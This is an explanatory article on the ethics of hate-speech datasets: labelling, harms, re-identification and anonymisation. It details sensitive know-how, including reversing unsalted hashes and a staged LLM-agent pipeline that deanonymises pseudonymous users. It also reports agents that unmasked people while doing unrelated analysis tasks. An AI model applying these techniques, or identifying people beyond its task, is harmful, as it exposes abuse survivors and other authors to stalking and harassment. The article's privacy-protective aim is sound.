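# The ethics of releasing discrimination data, reporting findings from it and deploying models trained on it

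## What discrimination data contains and whom it can harm

Discrimination data consists of posts, usually from social media, that express, report, condemn or discuss unequal or hostile treatment of people because of their group. Researchers use these posts to study how people talk about race, religion, sex or nationality, and to train classifiers, which are models that assign a text a label or score such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Platforms increasingly use classifiers to help decide which posts to remove. The data raises ethical questions because the posts have authors, many posts describe other people, and a classifier's mistakes can harm people.

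In *ArabDiscrim*, Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) assembled one of the larger collections, with 293,056 Arabic posts from public Facebook pages, dated July 2014 to July 2024. They selected the posts with a lexicon of 200 terms, half about racism and half about discrimination more broadly, and expanded the terms to catch inflected forms. They included a post if its text, or the text in its image, matched a term or a phrase such as "on the basis of nationality". Each record includes the page's name and ID and the post's counts of reactions, comments and shares.

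The team shares the corpus with researchers who apply for it and asks them not to release identifiable information, to report results carefully, and to consider the ethics of deploying models trained on the data.

### One corpus, several kinds of post

A lexicon finds words, and people use the same words to opposite ends. Here are four invented posts about a made-up group, all of which a search for "discrimination" would return:

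- "Call it discrimination if you like. Never rent to northerners, they ruin every building."
- "The landlord in Mill Street hung up when he heard my accent. Third time since I started at the hospital. This is discrimination."
- "Court fines landlord for discrimination against northern tenants."
- "'Never rent to northerners'? That's discrimination, and you should be ashamed of yourself."

The first post is hateful and targets northerners. The second is a testimony, in which someone describes discrimination they suffered or witnessed. The third is news. The fourth is counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate and often quotes it, so the post contains the same offensive sentence as the first.

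Zaghouani and colleagues say ArabDiscrim includes news reports, anti-racism advocacy and academic discussion alongside directly discriminatory posts, but no human has labelled which post is which. The lexicon probably tilts the mixture towards people talking about discrimination, because people who post hate seldom call it that. Its most frequent racism terms are words like "racist", "incitement" and "persecution" rather than slurs, and "equality" is the second most frequent term in the other half. The unlabelled data cannot support the paper's description of Facebook's text-only posts as "pure textual hate" or its use of posting times as evidence of when hate peaks.

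Where annotators have sorted such a corpus by hand, openly hostile posts are a minority. *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 1,816 labelled tweets about poor people, 29% expressed the writer's own bias, 40% reported or criticised the bias of others, and 32% did neither. The researchers had picked topics likely to contain bias, so these shares don't describe Twitter as a whole.

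The share of negative comments in a dataset can depend heavily on how the comments were selected. *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, drawn partly at random and partly by keyword. Among the randomly drawn comments that mentioned gender and had an agreed label, 18% were negative and 67% neutral. Across the whole set, including the keyword comments, the negative share was 46%.

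Testimonies can reveal personal details about the people who write them. The second invented post reveals that its writer has a northern accent, works at a hospital and was looking for a flat in Mill Street. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (Gunturi, Mun and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,312 Reddit comments that answer a racial stereotype with a story. In 60% of them the writer was the story's protagonist, and in 36% the writer disclosed belonging to the targeted group. A language model labelled the comments, and on a test set it agreed with the human majority 86% of the time about whether a comment was such a story. These comments are persuasive because of their personal detail, so a researcher cannot simply remove it and keep the testimony.

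### How a post gets its label

There is no agreed definition of hate speech, so somebody has to decide which posts count as hateful. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* page offers a working definition, which is communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, on the basis of who they are. It also notes that international human rights law has no universal definition. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) points out that free-speech law in the United States protects hate speech that many other countries restrict. Platforms also change their rules. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, rewrote its rules to permit allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, so a label that means "breaks Facebook's rules" is accurate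 only as of a particular date.

Research definitions vary just as much. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, took apart 20 definitions and found 14 distinct elements, such as whether hate can be implicit and whether its consequences matter. The differences decide real cases. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, compared the definitions behind four English datasets:

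- One excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual.
- HateCheck, a set of constructed test cases, counts counter-speech as non-hateful, along with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use without hostility.
- Another dataset's definition leaves counter-speech and quotation unmentioned, so the fourth invented post has no settled label under it.

When the team gave models each dataset's definition, up to 28% of a model's predictions changed. Agreement with the human labels improved significantly in 29% of the comparisons and worsened in another 29%. Giving a model the definition evidently does not guarantee that the model applies it as the annotators did.

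The annotators, who read posts and assign the labels, also disagree with each other. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, had 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments labelled for sexism, each by three native speakers of its dialect. The three disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. Among the Moroccan annotators, who all read the same comments, one called 33.2% sexist and another 55.3%. The annotators seem to have drawn the line in different places. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since every annotator scored at least 95% on hidden test items with clear answers. In HateXplain, a widely used English dataset with separate labels for "hateful" and "offensive", 42.6% of all annotator disagreement is between those two labels, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026).

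Guidelines can close some of the gap. Bazaid and Zubiaga told annotators that a woman's own account of mistreatment is not sexist, which protects testimonies from the most obvious mislabelling. But datasets commonly keep only the majority label, so a 2–1 split looks the same as a unanimous vote. A "hateful" label in such a dataset means that at least two of the three annotators judged the text hateful under the instructions they were given.

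### Who can be harmed, from collection to deployment

Collecting discrimination data first affects the people who wrote the posts, whether they wrote hate or testimony. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a retrospective by ArabDiscrim's lead author, observes that people posting online may not expect researchers to gather their words into a dataset. ArabDiscrim takes posts from public pages and leaves out private profiles and users' comments. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because some pages belong to a single blogger. Collection also affects people named in posts, such as a tenant in a news story or a neighbour in an insult, who did not write the post and cannot delete it.

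Labelling shifts the burden to annotators, who read hostile material for hours. *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies* (Al Emadi and Zaghouani, 2024) examined how prolonged exposure affects the mental and physical health of annotators and researchers. The burden is uneven. Participants in a workshop for *Queering the Audits* (2026) worried that queer annotators routinely face concentrated homophobic and transphobic abuse in their work, on top of the stigma they already live with. They also cited press reports of Kenyan annotators earning less than $2 an hour with inadequate psychological support.

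Discrimination data can also contain testimony from its annotators. In the experiment behind *Activating the Annotator* (2026), researchers asked annotators to reflect on their own experience of marginalisation before labelling, and several disclosed discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status. The researchers then had to check those accounts for identifying detail before releasing them, as they would with a stranger's post.

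Training a model on the labels harms nobody directly, but the model will probably repeat the annotators' mistakes on posts that no annotator has read. Participants in *Queering the Audits* gave the example of annotators unfamiliar with queer culture who mark drag performances and queer health discussions as harmful but allow equivalent heterosexual content. Four people contributed to that part of the audit, so the example shows how the error can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

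Once a dataset is released, someone can search it for a particular person. Zaghouani and colleagues acknowledge that their own corpus carries a risk of re-identification, which means linking a record back to the person or account it came from. The author of a testimony may have the most to lose if a landlord or employer recognises the story. People who wrote hateful posts can also be exposed, and someone who quoted an insult to condemn it can be wrongly labelled as hateful. ArabDiscrim warns that malicious users could also harm targeted groups by mining the lexicon or the posts for new targets to harass, or by using them to improve models that generate hate speech.

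A paper that mistakenly reports that one community produces or attracts unusual amounts of hate can harm everyone in that community, including people who never posted. Quoting abusive posts exposes new readers to the abuse, including some who belong to the group it attacks. *Online racism, online mental health engagement, depression, and suicide risk* cites research in which Black, Asian American and Pacific Islander adults aged 18 to 29 reported depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts from online racism, which includes witnessing it as well as being its direct target. The link may run both ways, since people who already have suicidal thoughts may spend more time online. The research also does not measure the effect of a single quotation in an academic paper, which is presumably much smaller.

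**Deployment.** A classifier can over-moderate by flagging harmless posts or under-moderate by missing hateful ones. Gunturi and colleagues warn that over-moderation can affect the stories people tell against racism. Under-moderation leaves the targeted group to read the hateful posts. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* cautions that the same tools can also serve surveillance or censorship, which can harm authors even when the system classifies their posts correctly.

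### Measuring a classifier's mistakes

Four measures describe how a classifier errs. Suppose one reads 1,000 posts, of which 50 are hateful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and a classifier flags 100 posts, 40 of which are hateful. Prevalence is the true share of posts that are hateful, here 5% (50 of 1,000). Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, here 80% (40 of 50). Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 40% (40 of 100). The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, here about 6% (60 of 950).

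Most of the flagged posts are harmless, even with a false positive rate of only 6%, because harmless posts are so much more common than harmful ones. The classifier flags 10% of all posts, twice the share that is actually harmful. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide, since this classifier labels about 93% of posts correctly and one that never flagged anything would label about 95% correctly.

The averages can also hide whom the errors affect. Suppose 30 of the 950 harmless posts are testimonies and the classifier flags 15 of them. The false positive rate for testimonies is then 50%, against about 5% for the other harmless posts, but every figure in the table stays the same. The top row assumes that someone has already decided which 50 posts are hateful. If annotators disagreed as much as the Moroccan readers above, a different annotator would have counted a different number of hateful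 posts.

### How often dataset papers discuss ethics

Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate-speech datasets and recorded what their creators reported. Creators gave no definition of hate speech for 23 datasets and no information about annotator demographics for 78. Fourteen papers reported that an ethics board had approved or exempted the work, and another 27 discussed ethical matters without saying whether a board had reviewed it. These last two figures count papers, some of which introduced more than one dataset, so they cannot be converted directly into percentages of the 135 datasets. Wang and colleagues caution that work may have been reviewed even if the paper does not say so, and they see more discussion of ethics in recent papers.

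Anonymisation was the most common ethical topic, discussed in 21 papers. Eleven papers considered misuse of the data, typically concluding that the benefits outweighed the harm, and nine discussed the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers. The survey's discussion of ethics doesn't report how many papers considered the people a classifier might wrongly flag.

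## How a released post can be traced to its author

An attacker, meaning anyone who tries to re-identify an author, can trace a post in several ways even after the username is deleted. Some methods find the account that published the post, which identifies the author if the account uses a real name. Others identify the person behind a pseudonymous account. An attacker can also combine the two by finding the account, reading everything else on it, and working out who owns it.

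### Identifiers, post IDs and text search

The text of a released post often still contains direct identifiers. People sign their posts, link to their own profiles and address each other by username. Software easily catches a word that starts with "@", but it can miss a nickname with one letter changed or a surname that is also an ordinary word. In *Wiki-Talkie*, Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) replaced usernames in a dataset of discussions between Wikipedia editors, but warn that real names and unusually written usernames may remain.

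Anyone who has a post's ID can fetch the post from the platform while it is still online, and the platform normally shows the author next to it. Each ArabDiscrim record includes the page name. When the page belongs to a single blogger, that name identifies the author as well as a username would, without anyone having to fetch the post.

If a dataset includes a post's text but no ID, an attacker can look for the original by pasting a distinctive sentence into a search engine or the platform's own search box. The same method works on a post that a research paper quotes word for word. It works better on Wikipedia, which keeps signed and dated discussions in a public archive, than on sites that have poor search or hide posts behind a login. Deleting the post may not prevent this, since third parties keep copies of many public sites.

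These searches also find people who are mentioned in a post but did not write it. A filter for usernames removes the "@" handle of someone who was insulted, but not "the new cashier at the bakery in Mill Street". The cashier may have no account and may never learn that the post exists. Identifying the author can expose other people too, because readers can then work out who "my manager" or "my ex-husband" is. The name of a friend or colleague is also a clue to the author's identity.

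### Why hashing a username may not hide it

Researchers often want to hide usernames but still know which posts share an author, for example to keep one person's posts from appearing in both the training and the test data. A common solution is to hash the usernames. A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length, and the same text always produces the same code. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate the text from a code produced by SHA-256, a standard hash function.

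An attacker doesn't need to. Usernames are public, so the attacker can hash every username on a list and see which codes turn up in the dataset. Suppose the list has 100 million usernames and the computer hashes 10 million a second:

100,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 per second = 10 seconds

After ten seconds the attacker has a table that pairs each username with its code, and can use it to identify every author in the dataset whose username is on the list. The table also works on any other dataset whose creators hashed the same platform's usernames in the same way.

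Hashed numbers are even easier to recover than hashed names, because the attacker needs no list. *U-Sticker* (2025), which presents a dataset of the stickers people send in chat groups, describes its hashed user IDs as "irreversible". The original IDs were numbers of five to ten digits. There are about 10 billion such numbers, so the computer in the example could try them all in about 17 minutes. Spain's data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor say in their guidance that re-identification becomes more likely if the attacker knows what kind of thing the codes stand for, such as one operator's phone numbers, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority and EDPS release guidance on hashing for data pseudonymization*.

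Sometimes the recipient of hashed data already has a list of identifiers to check it against. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, for allegedly sharing health data with Facebook, including customers' hashed email addresses. The complaint alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would undo the hashing (Minimize Regret, *No, Hashing Still Doesn’t Make Your Data Anonymous*, 2024). Facebook presumably only had to hash its own users' addresses and compare the results. It allegedly learned who was seeking counselling and used that to target advertisements.

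Researchers can defeat this attack by adding a long, secret random value, called a salt, to every username before hashing it. The attacker then has to guess the salt as well as the username. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all on a single username at 10 million a second would take roughly 10²⁴ years. A four-digit salt has only 10,000 possible values, so it lengthens the attack from ten seconds to about 28 hours. If the salt leaks, the attack takes ten seconds again.

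For *ChildGuard*, Kashyap, Azeez and colleagues (2025) collected 351,877 posts and comments from X, Reddit and YouTube to study hate speech against children. Their software looked for names, usernames and locations and replaced most of what it found with SHA-256 codes, so a name has the same code wherever it appears. The paper does not mention a salt. If the team didn't use one, anybody with a list of usernames can reverse the codes. Real names are hardly safer, because hashing every pairing of 10,000 first names with 100,000 surnames takes 100 seconds. Some of the names in the dataset may well belong to children targeted by the posts.

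Fucci and colleagues salted their hashes and store the salt apart from the dataset, where only the principal investigator can access it. They say this does not make the data anonymous, because Wikipedia's discussions are public and a motivated reader could find an author by searching for a distinctive phrase. They add that collecting and structuring the discussions may make such searches easier. ChildGuard carries the same risk wherever the original posts are still searchable, but its ethics statement does not discuss it.

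Researchers can also replace usernames without hashing them. *SMHD* (2018), a collection of Reddit posts for studying mental health conditions, used random identifiers. A random identifier isn't computed from the username, so the username can't be worked out from it. *HateDay* (2024), a dataset of tweets from a single day, replaced every username with the same token, @USER.

| What replaces the username | Can someone with a list of usernames reverse it? | Do one person's posts stay linked? |
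|---|---|---|
| Hash without a salt | Yes, in seconds or minutes | Yes |
| Hash with a long, secret salt | Not unless the salt leaks | Yes |
| One random code per person | Not unless the key to the codes leaks | Yes |
| The same token for everyone | No | No |

### What a persistent code gives away

Even a code that nobody can reverse helps an attacker if it stays the same across a person's posts, because the attacker can use it to group those posts. Together, the posts show the person's habits of punctuation, spelling and word choice, among other things, and a program can compare those habits with the ones in another set of texts.

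In *Keep It Private*, Bao and Carpuat (2024) had a program use comments by 100 Reddit users to look for those writers among 68,000. The program placed the right writer among its top eight candidates 2% of the time when given one comment and 93% of the time when given sixteen.

A newer test used posts that are closer to testimonies. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, gathered Reddit posts in which people disclosed financial hardship, and made two separate bundles of posts for each of 250 users. A program then tried to match the bundles. With one post in each bundle, it ranked the right user among the top eight candidates 45.6% of the time, compared with about 3% by guessing. The figure rose to 81.2% with two posts, 98% with four and 100% with eight. The single-post result is much higher than Bao and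 Carpuat's, probably because the program had 250 people to choose from instead of 68,000. Tweets would be harder to match because, as Ma and colleagues note, they often contain little besides usernames, links and brief reactions.

A match in style connects one set of writings to another, so it can identify the author only if the second set belongs to a known person. Someone who describes abuse from a throwaway account could be identified this way if they also discuss football from an account under their own name.

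Some hate-speech datasets contain many posts by each author. *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (2026), which studies how building hate-speech detectors endangers the people who wrote the posts, uses 1,154 Reddit comments by 25 frequent posters. That is about 46 comments each, nearly three times as many as Bao and Carpuat's program needed to reach 93%.

A persistent code also links indirect identifiers across an author's posts. One post mentions a night shift, another a town and a third a daughter's school, and together they may fit only one person. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search histories without their names, and outsiders identified some users from their searches. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the exercise with an AI agent, a language model that could search the web and carry out a task in several steps.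 They excluded histories in which people had searched for their own names, then picked 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. The agent traced ten of these to specific people, and the researchers confirmed each match against public evidence. Because they chose histories rich in clues, this one-in-four rate is not an estimate for AOL's users in general.

### What language models have changed

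Tracing someone from scattered details used to take a skilled person hours, which protected most people because nobody would go to the trouble. Two studies from early 2026 measured how much of that protection is left.

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published interviews in which 1,250 professionals talked about how they use AI, with some details redacted. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. A model with web search then looked for these publications and correctly identified them for six interviews. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Finding a paper narrows the search to its authors, and a few of the publications were theses with a single author. Li reported the results to Anthropic, which replied that participants had consented to the release of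 their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran a larger set of experiments. The first covered 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts, removing the user's name, usernames and links but keeping details such as employers, interests and the names of people they knew. An agent with web access then tried to identify each user. It named the right person for 226 of the 338, or 67%, and the wrong person for 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. It mostly declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

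The second experiment went in the opposite direction, from a known person to a pseudonymous account, as a stalker might. The team had 987 LinkedIn profiles to match against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, and did it in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads each person's posts and writes a short profile of whatever might identify them.
2. **Search.** A program compares the profiles numerically and shortlists the most similar ones.
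3. **Reason.** A stronger model studies the shortlist and picks the best match, or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The model scores its confidence, so that the attacker can discard doubtful matches.

Precision is the share of proposed matches that are right, and recall is the share of people the attack matches correctly. At 99% precision, the four-stage attack had a recall of 45.1%, compared with 0.1% for an older method adapted from an attack on film ratings released by Netflix. The first two stages alone reached 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from having a model compare the shortlisted people in detail.

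The attack did much worse when people revealed less. Lermen and colleagues split the comments of 9,781 Reddit users by film forum, reduced each half to a list of opinions about films, and tried to match the halves. The attack matched 2.8% of users at 99% precision. Its success depended heavily on how many films the halves had in common. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. When the team instead split users' general Reddit comments into two periods with a year's gap between them, the attack matched about a third of users at 99% precision.

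They also tried their agent on the Anthropic interviews. It identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and proposed two other names that didn't fit. These interviews had no answer key, so the researchers judged the matches by hand, as Li did.

### How far the results apply to discrimination data

The people in these tests were easier to find than most. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they weren't trying hard to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that recall may be lower for ordinary accounts. Many of the people were also programmers and scientists, whose work leaves a public record. A hospital cleaner who describes a racist landlord probably has no list of publications to match the post against.

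Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses, at least, should carry over. But even if it does, a larger share of the proposed names will be wrong when fewer authors have a public profile. Suppose an attack names the right person for 50% of authors with a profile and a wrong person for 1% of all authors. If all 10,000 authors in a dataset have a profile, the attack produces 5,000 right names and 100 wrong ones. If only 100 of them do, it produces 50 right names and 100 wrong ones. An attacker can compensate by keeping only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if just one Reddit account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their attack could still find about 9% of the matchable accounts at 90% precision.

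A more recent study shows that the risk of being identified depends heavily on how much information about a person is public. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had taken questions on Reddit under their own identities. The five best of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47–48% of the interviews. Three models named the right person in 15–28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training. Wen and Li also examined all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews but could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. The method may explain part of the gap, because they used a smaller model for the real interviews and had no answer key. The artificial interviews also described only people with public web pages, and Wen and Li warn against reading their figures as the risk for the general population.

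The amount of text also affects how easily a post can be traced. Each of Wen and Li's interviewees speaks about 800 words, and the Reddit and Hacker News tests used people's whole posting histories. Many hate-speech datasets hold one post per author, often a sentence or two long. None of the experiments that identified someone by name started with so little text, and a lone insult with no personal detail probably gives a language model no clues about who wrote it.

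Releasing one post per author protects the author only if the post can't be traced to their account. An attacker who finds the post by its ID or a text search can read the account's whole history, which puts them in roughly the same position as Lermen and colleagues' agent. A persistent code also exposes an author's history, because it links their posts within the dataset. A researcher who releases 40 posts under one code reveals history that a one-post dataset would have left out, however well the code hides the username.

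The experiments also leave out attackers who know the author. The landlord in Mill Street can recognise the tenant from a single testimony, because he remembers hanging up on someone with a northern accent who worked at the hospital. For testimonies, this may well be the most serious risk, and a test based on public web pages cannot measure it.

The risk is likely to grow after release, because models are getting better at identifying people and nobody can recall a dataset that others have downloaded. Wen and Li compared models on 143 interviews in which at least one of their set-ups had identified the right person. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named the right person in 42% of them, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, did so in 95% at its highest reasoning setting. Identification may also happen without an attacker. Ko and colleagues constructed cases in which agents were given ordinary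 analysis tasks that did not ask for anyone's identity, and Claude 4.5 linked the data to the right person in 16 of 20.

### Who is hurt when a match succeeds

For someone who described abuse, the danger usually comes from a particular person, such as a landlord, a manager or a former partner who has been looking for them. Lermen and colleagues include abuse survivors, activists and whistleblowers among the people who depend on anonymity, and they list stalking and harassment as likely harms. The testimony may be entirely true, so the author can't limit the damage by correcting it. Linking a post to its author also exposes more than the testimony. Ko and colleagues point out that once a search history has a name attached, queries about illness, debt, lawsuits and family crises become part of that person's biography. The same is true of the other posts on the author's account.

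People who posted hate can lose their jobs or receive threats if someone identifies them. Some readers will feel that they deserve it, and there is a serious argument for this, since they chose to post in public and the people they attacked have an interest in knowing who is threatening them. A research dataset adds little to a target's ability to report the original post to the platform or the police, but it lets someone filter thousands of posts for the label "hateful" and trace the people who wrote them in bulk, for a few dollars each. Some of those posts will be years old, some will have been written by teenagers, and the label may rest on the votes of two annotators out of three. *HateDay* replaced usernames to protect hateful users as well as their victims, which seems right, if only because a dataset that exposes one group will usually expose the other.

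The dataset may wrongly label someone as hateful, perhaps for condemning an insult or using a reclaimed slur. The label looks like a research finding, and the person has probably never heard of the dataset and so cannot dispute it. The false accusation may be especially damaging to someone who belongs to the targeted group or campaigns on its behalf.

A failed match can also hurt people. Wen and Li looked at cases in which the right person appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer. In 81.6% of these cases, it named another specific person, so an attacker who trusted the result would blame the wrong person for the post.

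## Anonymising posts and what a trained classifier retains

Researchers can make an author harder to trace by changing the text of a post before they release it or train a classifier on it. The main methods each remove a different part of what identifies the author. Take this invented post:

> Mr Hale in Mill Street told me northerners are filth..... and i'd just done a night shift at the hospital!!

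The post names a man and his street. It also gives the author's workplace and hours, which are indirect identifiers, and shows some of the author's writing habits: a row of dots, a lower-case "i" and two exclamation marks. It is a testimony that repeats someone else's insult. The altered versions below are illustrations written by hand.

### Masking names

The simplest method is to have a program find direct identifiers and delete them or replace them with labels:

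> [PERSON] in [ADDRESS] told me northerners are filth..... and i'd just done a night shift at the hospital!!

OpenAI offers a free model, Privacy Filter, to help anonymise text by masking eight kinds of item: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web links, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. On a standard test it found 98% of the identifiers. At that rate, it would miss about 200 in a dataset containing 10,000. OpenAI warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers, that its performance may vary across languages and naming conventions, and that it can mask too much or too little in short texts, which include most social-media posts.

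OpenAI also states that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool", and the masked post shows why. None of the eight categories covers jobs or punctuation habits, so the hospital, the night shift and the dots all remain. A language-model agent could use the facts to help identify the author, as could a program that compares writing styles, using the dots. Ma and colleagues add that attackers can sometimes recover the masked words from background knowledge, from related documents, or by having a model fill the gaps. Masking probably protects Mr Hale, whom the post names, more than it protects the author.

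### Replacing words with noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about the input it came from. Let M be a program that alters text at random. M satisfies differential privacy with a setting ε (epsilon) if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any output z:

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = z]

In other words, no input can be more than e^ε times as likely as another to produce a given output. When ε is 0.1, this factor is about 1.1, so someone who sees the output learns almost nothing about which input produced it. When ε is 3, the factor is about 20.

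Many programs apply this to one word at a time. They represent each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, add random noise to the numbers, and pick the word closest to the result. With mild noise, the post might become:

> Mr Hart near Miller Road said me southerners are dirt..... but i'd only did a evening shift at the clinic!!

The insult now targets a different group, which would make the post useless for studying who receives abuse. Stronger noise could change "filth" to "harvest" and remove the insult.

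Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* why the protection is also weaker than it sounds. The settings for single words add up over a post. If a program treats each of the 20 words in the example with ε = 3, the setting for the whole post is 60 and the factor is about 10²⁶, which is too large to limit anything in practice. Most word-by-word programs also let the factor grow with the distance between two words' meanings, so they are better at hiding whether the author wrote "hospital" or "clinic" than whether the author wrote "hospital" or "beach". The output has as many words as the original, and together they reveal enough context for a reader of the noisy post to guess that the author does shift work in health care.

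Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues asked language models to reconstruct the original texts from noisy ones. The models could often infer the meaning, which sometimes helped an attacker. In other settings the reconstructed text protected authors better than the noisy text did, and it always read better. The team therefore suggests that researchers run the reconstruction themselves and release its output.

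Whether noise hides an author's style depends on whether the attacker trains on noisy text. Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes (2026), in *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution*, added noise to reviews by ten frequent users of Yelp, a site for reviewing businesses. They trained a program on the original reviews to recognise who wrote each one, and measured it by F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. It scored 94 on reviews without noise and about 15 on reviews with the strongest noise. When they trained it on noisy reviews instead, it scored about 78.

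The noise removed what a researcher would want to study in the reviews but left most of what an attacker needs. The score of a classifier that told positive reviews from negative ones fell from 88 to 48 and was identical in every run, as it would be if the classifier gave every review the same answer. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) had already argued for testing against attackers who adapt, since anyone who knows the method can use it to alter their own texts and train on them.

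NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that noise has a bigger impact on small groups and can create or amplify bias. If a dataset has 5,000 posts about one group and 40 about another, noise could easily wipe out any pattern in the 40.

### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can restate a post in neutral prose:

> I had just finished a night shift at the hospital when Mr Hale of Mill Street told me that northerners are filthy.

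The rewrite removes the dots and the lower-case "i" but keeps every fact. Rewriting therefore hides the writer's style, but removing names and other details takes a separate step.

Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, had a small language model read five texts by an author, describe the author's tone, vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length, and then rewrite other texts to suppress those habits. They tested it on the nine most frequent Google reviewers in Illinois. A program that recognised the reviewers scored an F1 of 77 on the original reviews and 21 on the rewritten ones. When the team retrained it on rewritten reviews, its score recovered to 35. It recovered much less than on the noisy Yelp reviews, although the two studies used different authors and attackers. A second rewriting model of similar size kept more of the original wording and left the score at 48.

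*Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) describes a method that rewrites each student's posts to be closer to the average style of a group of similar writers. This lowered the success of both general-purpose and specialised attackers, most of all for the strongest attacker.

Rewriting posts can also make their writers easier to identify. *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (2026) reports tests on emails by seven employees of Enron, an American energy company. A simple program for recognising who wrote each email had an F1 of 82.5 on the originals and 97 after a rewriting tool called StyleRemix had altered them in its adaptive mode. The tool may have given each person a consistent new style that was easier to recognise than the old one. A researcher would not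 notice this by reading the rewritten text, so rewritten posts need testing against an attacker before release.

### Keeping only the words that matter for detecting hate

If a dataset's only purpose is to train hate-speech classifiers, a researcher can throw away whatever a classifier doesn't need. *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (HSD stands for hate speech detection) presents a method called AgnoSpeech that does this in three steps:

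1. **Redact.** A program masks names and other direct identifiers.
2. **Distil.** A second program works out how much each word contributes to detecting hate, and keeps the top 60%. In the more thorough of two versions, it removes one word at a time and measures how far a hate-speech model's confidence moves.
3. **Restore.** The program puts some of the deleted words back at random so that the text is easier to read.

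After redaction, the example has 18 words, counting each label as one. Keeping 11 of them might produce:

> [PERSON] northerners are filth and just done a night at the

The anonymised version drops the hospital and the dots, but it also drops "told me", and without those words the testimony reads like an insult by its author. AgnoSpeech might keep them in practice, since the choice depends on the model that ranks the words. The risk is greatest for testimonies and counter-speech, because often only a few ordinary words, such as "he said" or "don't", separate them from hate. The study sorted posts only into hateful and not hateful, so it could not measure how often this happens.

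The method takes little computing time. The thorough version needs 7.5 milliseconds per post on a graphics processor, and a faster version needs about half a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

### Does a hate-speech classifier pick up who wrote a post?

The same study tested whether classifiers trained on hate-speech data also carry information about who wrote the posts. The team used two existing datasets that recorded each post's author and hate label. They selected the comments by the 25 most frequent Reddit authors from the first, and 6,792 tweets by the ten most frequent authors from the second, where they could still fetch 9,523 tweets. They then trained BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, to detect hate in each dataset, keeping a fifth of the selected posts for testing. The classifiers labelled 89% of the Reddit test comments and 91% of the test tweets correctly.

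BERT turns each post into a list of 768 numbers, which the classifier uses to make its decision. The team ran a linear probe, training a simple statistical model to predict who wrote a post from those numbers alone. They also ran the probe on BERT as it was before any hate-speech training.

| Probe's success at naming the author | 25 Reddit authors | 50 Reddit authors | 10 Twitter authors |
|---|---|---|---|
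| Always guessing the most frequent author | 8.2% | 4.5% | 53.1% |
| BERT before hate-speech training | 40.7% | 25.4% | 84.0% |
| BERT after hate-speech training | 39.8% | 21.7% | 88.2% |

The probe identified authors far more often than guessing would, but nearly all of this accuracy was present before BERT was trained on hate labels. After training, the probe correctly attributed two fewer comments out of 231 for the 25 Reddit authors and 13 fewer out of 359 for the 50 authors. Training helped the probe only on Twitter, by about 58 tweets out of roughly 1,360.

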